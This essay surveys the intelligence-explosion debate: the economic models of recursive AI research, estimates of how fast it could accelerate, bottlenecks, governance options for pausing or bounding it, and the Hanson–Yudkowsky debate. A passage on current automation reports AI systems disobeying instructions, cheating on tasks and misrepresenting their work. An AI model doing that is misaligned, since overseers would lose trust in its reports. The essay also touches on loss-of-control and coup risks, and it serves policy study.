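# Whether an AI intelligence explosion could be centrally managed, and how its damage could be limited

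## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to manage one

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The idea dates from the late 1950s, but it has become a practical question because AI companies now hand large parts of their own research to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote only a few percent of the code approved at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, in January 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. In August 2026 they also carried out 26% of Anthropic's research and development on their own, with only broad human supervision, compared with 1% in March. Chan and colleagues judge that such gains are not yet enough to set off an explosion, but that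 newer systems are likely approaching that point.

### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an intelligence "explosion" in 1959 and gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good wanted the machine built soon, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on this.

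The argument works only if the design step repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a process in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement and uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and an explosion is one of several possible outcomes.

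Good gave no timetable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "takeoff" for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people in virtually every field. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's (2014) reading guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, mainly because of a point called "crossover", after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than its developers' work does. Grace doubted this argument because it assumes that more effort brings faster progress. When Grace compared public funding for renewable energy with the technology's progress, the two showed surprisingly little relationship. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*,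 found Bostrom's case provocative but thought it hardly settled the issue.

Few writers since Bostrom defend the minutes-to-days version. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls it very unlikely, because computing hardware is limited and training a new model takes about three months. People now argue about an explosion that would fit years of progress into months, which falls mostly in Bostrom's moderate band.

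In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) observes that a gradual takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems turn out to have design flaws. Sarma adds that if the first systems are sound, a sudden takeoff would disrupt society less than a drawn-out one.

Takeoff can also be measured by its effect on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents Bostrom's scale alongside that of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The two measures can differ, because capabilities could advance rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy outside hardly changed. A government that relied on economic statistics would then learn of the explosion only when the company released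 its results.

### Three feedback loops

A feedback loop drives an intelligence explosion. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which then join it. Older technologies have similar loops. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for instance, but people still do much of the work in between. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the whole process, so that each advance speeds up more of the work leading to the next.

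Several frictions work against an intelligence explosion. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments use scarce compute (the hardware and processing that AI runs on), some tasks are hard to automate, and training runs take time. Researchers express the balance between growing AI labour and diminishing returns as a single number, the returns to research effort.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops by what the AI systems improve. Of the companies in the table, Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print their circuits.

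| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Slowest step | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | Training a new model: about three months | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a new stock of chips: many months | The same owners, with indirect power for chip-industry firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
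| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, done by robots | Building new chip factories: years | A much wider industrial base, probably including China and the Gulf states |

An intelligence explosion could be driven by one of these loops or by several together. If the software loop is strong enough alone, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues call it an AI-technology explosion if it also requires better chip designs, and a full-stack or industrial explosion if it requires robots building more factories as well. They expect the software loop to start first, since the work is entirely digital and AI companies hold all the data about how they do it.

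Existing institutions are badly placed to watch that loop. Chan and colleagues found that current reporting rules, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators a company must report. A company's own staff, and any outside auditors it lets in, are therefore the most likely to notice a software explosion. The company could interrupt the loop by withdrawing compute from its automated researchers, and the operator of its data centre might be able to do the same. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways of pausing particular research workloads.

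Improving chip technology involves more organizations than improving software. A new chip design has to be manufactured before it can improve any AI system, and there are few leading factories and toolmakers. Their home governments could notice a sudden increase in new designs. Export-licensing offices, which already rule on foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, could delay a shipment. Neither power covers a company that is improving its software on chips it already owns.

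Chip production is the easiest loop to see and delay, because chip factories are too large to hide and planning authorities, environmental regulators and electricity grid operators can all hold up their construction. But these bodies act country by country, and Davidson and colleagues expect an industrial explosion to favour places with permissive rules and a strong industrial base, so a refusal in one country could send the factory to another.

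There is therefore the least oversight where an explosion would probably begin. The later institutions may still matter, because in one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after a gain equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in compute, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories.

### Grades of central management

Central management means that one authority, or a few acting as one, decides who may advance AI capabilities and how fast. In its most concentrated form, the authority develops the AI itself in a single project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one version, a US National Project. The American government would race to build advanced AI and then use it to establish unilateral control over AI development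 everywhere. Such a project would have to absorb or shut down its domestic competitors and stay ahead of foreign ones. If it succeeded completely, it would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order.

A licensing regime leaves the research to companies but requires each of them to get permission. The regulator needs access to the companies, enough expertise to understand what it finds there, and the power to refuse permission, but it doesn't need to be good at building AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses privately run power stations this way and posts resident inspectors at them. Chan and colleagues cite it as a model for placing outside auditors or supervisors within AI companies.

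The loosest grade is coordinated oversight, which has no single head. Several states agree on common rules, and each enforces them on its own territory. This depends on verification, which means that the states check one another's compliance without relying on anyone's word. Barnett and Scher favour a scheme of this type. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand, and eventually to use it for an internationally coordinated halt.

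Restraint can also arise without management. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries hold back because their rivals would sabotage any project that pulled ahead. AI progress might be slow in that world even though nobody chose the pace.

An objection to one grade of management may not apply to the others. A government might be very bad at running frontier research and still be able to refuse a licence.

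### Preventing, bounding and adapting

Whoever holds the authority also needs an aim, such as prevention, which means keeping the feedback loop from starting or strengthening. A global halt on frontier development or a ban on the most dangerous approaches to recursive self-improvement would do this. Ord lists such a ban among the possible restrictions.

Bounding lets the loop run but limits its speed, its reach or the harm it can do. Ord's list includes two limits on speed: a cap on monthly capability gains, and enforced pauses when systems reach particular levels. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting reach by running certain automated research systems only on isolated networks, so that neither the systems nor their results can escape. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that limits on reach should come before limits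 on intelligence, because even a brilliant system needs knowledge and the means to act, and cannot speed up a physical experiment by thinking harder. Most AI software research is purely digital work, in which tests take very little time, and Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker for such work.

Adaptation means accepting that progress will be fast and preparing society for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that technology would accelerate while human thought and institutional schedules would not. Some preparations therefore have to be made in advance, such as agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions. Adaptation overlaps with bounding. For example, stockpiling medical countermeasures against engineered viruses helps society adapt to dangerous knowledge and also caps the harm that knowledge can do.

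A simple example shows how bounding an intelligence explosion differs from preventing one. Suppose AI systems could do all of a company's AI research, and progress would then run at ten times today's pace, so that a year's worth of advances took about five weeks. A law could prevent this by forbidding companies to use AI systems for AI research at all, and a year's worth of advances would still take roughly a year. A law could instead bound it by permitting fully automated research but forbidding a company to raise its systems' capabilities in any one month by more than three months' worth of progress at today's pace. A year's worth of advances would then take four months. That is still very fast, but regulators and safety researchers would have almost three months more to examine those advances than they would with no law.

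The two laws also need different kinds of enforcement. Inspectors enforcing the ban look for a forbidden activity, while those enforcing the speed limit have to measure the results of a legal one, which requires an agreed measure of AI capability. That will be difficult, because Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how best to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in ability. Legislators could adjust the speed limit, loosening it as safety methods improved or tightening it until progress was no faster than today. At that level, it would prevent an explosion even if AI systems were doing all the research.

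### Ability and trust

Whether an authority could manage an intelligence explosion is a separate question from whether it could be trusted to do so. Its ability depends on whether it would learn what was happening in time, understand it, and have the means to make developers obey. Whether it could be trusted depends on what it would do with those means and who could stop it from misusing them.

In the ratings that Barnett and Scher give their scenarios, the two don't always go together. They rate the US National Project as low-risk for misuse by outsiders, since a single project can keep dangerous systems from spreading, but high-risk for "bad lock-in", their term for harmful values or conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate the international halt that they recommend as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but middling for lock-in, the same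 as today's lightly regulated world. These are their own judgements, and others would score the scenarios differently.

Abuse could also be less dramatic. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Having no authority at all is also dangerous, because a company far ahead in a software explosion would answer to very few people. Davidson and colleagues note that the leaders of such a project might use its AI systems to stage a coup.

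Even a perfectly trustworthy authority would not necessarily be right to act, because slowing progress also delays medical cures and other benefits. Chan and colleagues tell policymakers to weigh this delay alongside the risk of abuse. Someone who shared Good's belief that survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early would consider the delay itself dangerous.

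## How fast the feedback loop could run, and how much time that leaves to decide

How much time an authority would have to act during an intelligence explosion depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one larger, and on how long a round takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction kept growing. It doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

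Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to introduce three possible outcomes, without claiming that AI behaves like uranium. If the returns on improving intelligence are well below 1, the process dies out. If they are slightly above 1, economic growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If they are far above 1, a single system could improve itself very rapidly.

### A model of the loop

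Economists have since tried to estimate the returns from records of past research. Most of them start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, usually measured by how much useful work AI systems get out of a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a larger β, each further percentage gain takes more effort.

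While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it and that the stock of compute stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, g:

g = k · A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. A 1% rise in A therefore changes g by about (λ−β)%. Since A itself rises at the rate g, the growth rate changes over time like this:

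dg/dt = (λ−β) · g²

If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the growing workforce outruns the growing difficulty of the research. When r is exactly 1 the two balance and progress continues at a steady rate, and when r is below 1 progress slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. Both cross 1 at the same point, but they can differ elsewhere.)

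For r above 1, the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1 / ((λ−β) · g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and T is the time at which the formula gives infinite growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would interrupt the process before T. The formula is still useful for showing how the acceleration is spread out. The pace of progress doubles at half of T, reaches four times its starting value at three quarters of T, and reaches ten times at nine tenths of T. More than half the time before the tenfold point passes before the pace has even doubled.

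### From an estimate of r to a date

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI by comparing the number of published papers, a measure of research effort, with the rate at which software in each field improved. The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The 90% credible intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so the data for the last two fields are compatible with a fizzle.

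Chan and colleagues averaged the results across the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. Progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about eight and a half doublings. They added up the lengths of the first nine doublings and got 17 months.

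They added up doublings instead of solving the equation, but the formula gives practically the same answer. The answer changes slightly if the 4.5 months describes today's growth rate, and not the length of a first doubling that is already speeding up. The tenfold point then comes at 15 months.

The choice of r makes much more difference. With β left at 1.01, an r of 1.9 brings the tenfold point forward to about nine months, while an r of 1.2 delays it to 31 months. The starting pace matters just as much, because every date in the calculation is proportional to the length of the first doubling. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates of efficiency progress and got a rate that implies a doubling every nine months. That would turn Chan and colleagues' 17 months into almost three years.

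The averaged λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both give 1 as the upper limit for λ, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, the tenfold point comes after 23 months, so the same r can go with quite different speeds.

The 17-month estimate could also be too long, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when the automated workforce takes over. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. They divided the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number a model uses on a task that would take a person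 a working day.

### The time left for a decision

If progress reaches ten times today's pace at 18 months, Chan and colleagues' rounded figure, then T is 20 months, or about 1.67 years, and the pace doubles at ten months. The table shows how much progress would occur during an official body's three-month review, depending on when the review began, and how long it would take to make as much progress as six months brings at today's pace.

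| Months since full automation | Pace compared with today | Progress during a three-month review, in months at today's pace | Time for six months of today's progress to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 3 | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 2× | 7 | 2.6 months |
| 15 | 4× | 18 | 39 days |
| 18 | 10× | At least 30 | 16 days |

If a review began when progress was ten times as fast as today, at least two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen before it ended, even if the pace stopped rising the day the review began. The formula can't give the total if the pace kept rising, because it breaks down at 20 months, a month before the review would end. By the time the reviewers reported, the company would probably be several generations past the systems they had examined.

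The early months therefore matter much more to regulators than the later ones. If regulators acted when the pace doubled, they would have eight months before it reached tenfold, compared with three if they waited until it had quadrupled.

A doubling would be hard to see. The estimates that Tadepalli pooled put current efficiency gains anywhere from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. They measure somewhat different things, but a regulator choosing between them could easily mistake a real doubling for a change of method. Better measurement would not fully solve the problem. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation. Growth that looks weak now could strengthen later, and growth that looks strong could weaken.

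### Doubts about the estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" used in modern language models, which were largely inspired by work on computer vision. They tried a second method based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the combined growth in these inputs gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

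A more serious difficulty is that software improved while compute was also growing very fast. Some improvements are useful only at large scale, so they might not have appeared, or helped much, if compute had stayed fixed. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest systems. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If a software explosion had to rely on those other improvements, r would be far below 1.

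The true value of r could also be higher, because most estimates count efficiency gains in a model's main training run and ignore later improvements, such as further training or better tools. They also treat better AI as a larger number of equally able researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a gain in ability could be worth more than these estimates assume. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" and that nobody has properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

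The estimates make an explosion plausible, but they don't establish how likely it is. Governments can't use them to predict when one would happen, but the faster estimates are a good reason to prepare before better ones are available.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers need compute both to think and to test their ideas. A fixed stock of chips need not stop the feedback loop if they can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. But if every advance requires a certain number of large experiments, adding researchers soon achieves very little.

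In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how readily AI companies replace labour with compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if companies readily replace labour with compute when compute gets cheaper, and below 1 if each is of limited use without the other.

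The paper's first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour replace each other easily. In the second model, useful experiments have to grow with the size of frontier systems. Its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Under the first result, an explosion requires only that λ is greater than β, as in the basic model. Under the second, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their data can't settle which result is right, because they had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio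 has changed a lot, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, where extra labour always helps but the fixed amount of compute reduces its effect. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at frontier companies. In this case r has to be multiplied by labour's one-third share, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

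A compute bottleneck could prevent endless acceleration in software progress and still allow a large speed-up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which compute and labour are mild complements. In that example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. An official body would find that almost as hard to deal with as the explosion the bottleneck had prevented.

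Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the effect of compute directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve.

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies already get around this by having models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. AI research suits this method quite well, because an automated researcher can make a change and measure whether it helped. Subjects such as biology depend more on slow physical tests.

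### Tasks that resist automation

The basic model begins when AI systems can do all of the research. Before then, the work that only people can do might hold up the rest. If AI systems did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the last tenth at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth of its original time, however good the AI systems became.

Tadepalli's model covers this stage. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires the returns to each to be above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves quickly, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the supply of automated labour doesn't grow.

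Tadepalli estimated the returns on efficiency at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Capability was harder to measure, because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still required people. Tadepalli attributed a little under half of the growth to software rather than additional compute, and estimated the returns on capability at 3.45.

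These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only capability grew fast enough, and in 7%, only efficiency did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

On this evidence, hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than the supply of automated labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reached a compatible result by modelling the wider economy, where advances in one sector help research in others. When their simulation fully automated software research and 5% of research elsewhere, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the outcome as long as automation advanced fast enough.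 But Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest. Tadepalli's model also leaves out both the compute needed for experiments and any AI system that is better than the best people at judging what to study.

Efficiency returns of 1.07 are just enough for an explosion, but it would be slow. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, with β unchanged and an r of 1.07, the pace increases tenfold after about seven years. That would leave time for legislation and probably for a treaty. In Tadepalli's model, lowering the efficiency returns by only about 6% would prevent the explosion.

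### Parallel work and training time

Jones's equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a company with enough of them could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. AI research also involves steps that must happen in order. Researchers would have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's experiments and combine the results as well.

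Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort is useful at any one time. Better tools for coordination raise the ceiling, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises. If it keeps up with the automated workforce, the basic model's result stands. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

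Nobody knows which of these is right. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, and suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping. Automated researchers can share code and experiment logs without any training, so replacing human researchers with them might cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. A jump followed by a steady pace would give regulators very little warning, but at least the pace would not keep rising while they deliberated.

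Training runs set another limit. The basic model treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time taken to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time" and proves that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generation time has any minimum, that can't happen, however much each step adds. Progress could still accelerate dramatically.

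Ord thinks it very likely that there is a minimum length for each cycle of the feedback loop. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it, take only seconds, but they soon stop producing gains unless the underlying model changes too. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress first accelerates as AI systems shorten each cycle. When the cycles can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential, at a much higher rate than today's. Eventually it levels off as the systems approach some limit on their abilities.

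Companies might be able to shorten the cycle considerably. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. A company can also keep improving a model after its main training run, without starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

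Long training runs would not necessarily make an explosion easier to manage. If a run still took three months while research moved at ten times today's pace, each new model would be about two and a half years of today's progress ahead of the last. A regulator would have roughly four clear opportunities a year to intervene, and a great deal would depend on each. Ord warns that such large jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress, at today's pace, every year.

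### How far automation has come

No company has yet automated all of its AI research, so the 18 months in the table have not begun. The most detailed measurement of this automation comes from Anthropic, where the automated share of research rose from 1% to 26%. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers divided the work into 378 task categories, weighted each one by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI systems had automated it. They published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see whether the remaining 74% includes the tasks that matter most.

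Tadepalli's model shows what such a share might mean, with a formula for the most that research capacity could rise if compute were unlimited and people still had to do the remaining tasks. If the automated share were 26%, the ceiling would be about 2.2 times the capacity of the human staff alone. At 50% it would be about six times, and at 90% about 370 times. The actual gains could be much smaller. Still, a company could go from 1% to 26% without much visible acceleration, and the same 25-point increase later could have a far greater effect.

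Other evidence is less systematic. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. In 2023, the best systems could manage only tasks that took people seconds. In some situations, AI systems are now better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, although workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main programme.

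The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system that does well on a benchmark does not always make researchers more productive.

Chan and colleagues say that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating from that trend, they estimate that AI systems could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Ord notes that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours and mostly involve routine professional work on a computer, so the trend may not carry over to research that demands originality. If full automation did arrive in mid-2028 and the 17-month estimate were right, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace near the end of 2029. Ord, however, told Robert Wiblin in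 a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AI with general human-level ability could easily be more than a decade away.

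## Whether the explosion would happen in one place or many

An authority can apply rules to an intelligence explosion only if it knows which organisations and data centres are involved. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its home government could deal with it directly. If a dozen companies in several countries had the same feedback loop, the rules would need support from governments that compete with one another. If anyone could download the models that drive the loop, a regulator could not list everyone it had to reach.

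People who ask whether an explosion would be "local" or "distributed" may be asking how many organisations would have a working feedback loop, how quickly others would catch up with the leader, or whether the thing that improves would be a single AI system or a population of systems, companies and people. An explosion could be local in one sense and distributed in another. For example, a million AI systems doing research might all run in one company's data centres. The number of owners usually matters more to a regulator than the number of AI systems, because a regulator can fine an owner or order it to stop.

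### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were the first to set out the two positions in full, in blog posts in late 2008 that were later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each better tool to build the next. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

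The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long lead in one of the century's most powerful technologies, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of the project's funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

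Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the leader gets ahead of other competitors. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close together. The leader gets further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than some earlier innovations, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

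Yudkowsky agreed with every item but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that builds up from earlier wins together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AI systems would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

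Events since 2008 have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Engelbart's tools helped engineers without replacing any, but AI systems now carry out about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only broad supervision, which is recursivity in Yudkowsky's sense. However, no small team has pulled far ahead of the rest, and information has leaked about as freely as Hanson expected.

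Yudkowsky also mentioned outside forces that try to limit how much any competitor can win, and noted that their success depends on how well they monitor competitors and how fast they enforce the limits. A regulator would be one such force in an intelligence explosion.

### A society of minds

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how widely the gains would spread. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say the idea that a single mind would do the improving is almost certainly wrong. They predict an explosion that is "plural, social" and closely tied to human society.

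Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then allowed each generation to build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could do things none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for instance, could run a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the economy. In each case, a group became more intelligent. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the pattern, because language models learn from the accumulated writing of human societies and AI agents can now copy themselves, give subtasks to the copies and combine the results. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

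They conclude that worrying about a single superintelligence leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They would rather have governments and developers build institutions for mixed groups of people and AI agents, including AI systems that check other AI systems. They want agents to have roles like those in a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do, whoever fills those roles.

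Some of their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to several ordinary models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working at length before answering. Another AI system then searched the working for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and disagreements. DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of the ordinary model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

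Kim and colleagues tested whether this internal conversation improves answers. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

They also trained another small model on the puzzles, rewarding only correct and properly formatted answers, and it still began to question and contradict itself. Models first trained on examples of conversation learned faster than models first trained on examples of a single voice reasoning. In one comparison, the conversation-trained models reached 40% accuracy after 150 training steps, while the others reached about 18%.

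These results don't fully support the claim by Evans and colleagues that conversational structure causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The experiments that altered the structure used small models, mainly on arithmetic puzzles. For large models, Kim and colleagues found only a statistical association. The doubling in accuracy came from one pattern they had selected. When they strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, accuracy was only about four points higher than with randomly chosen patterns of other kinds.

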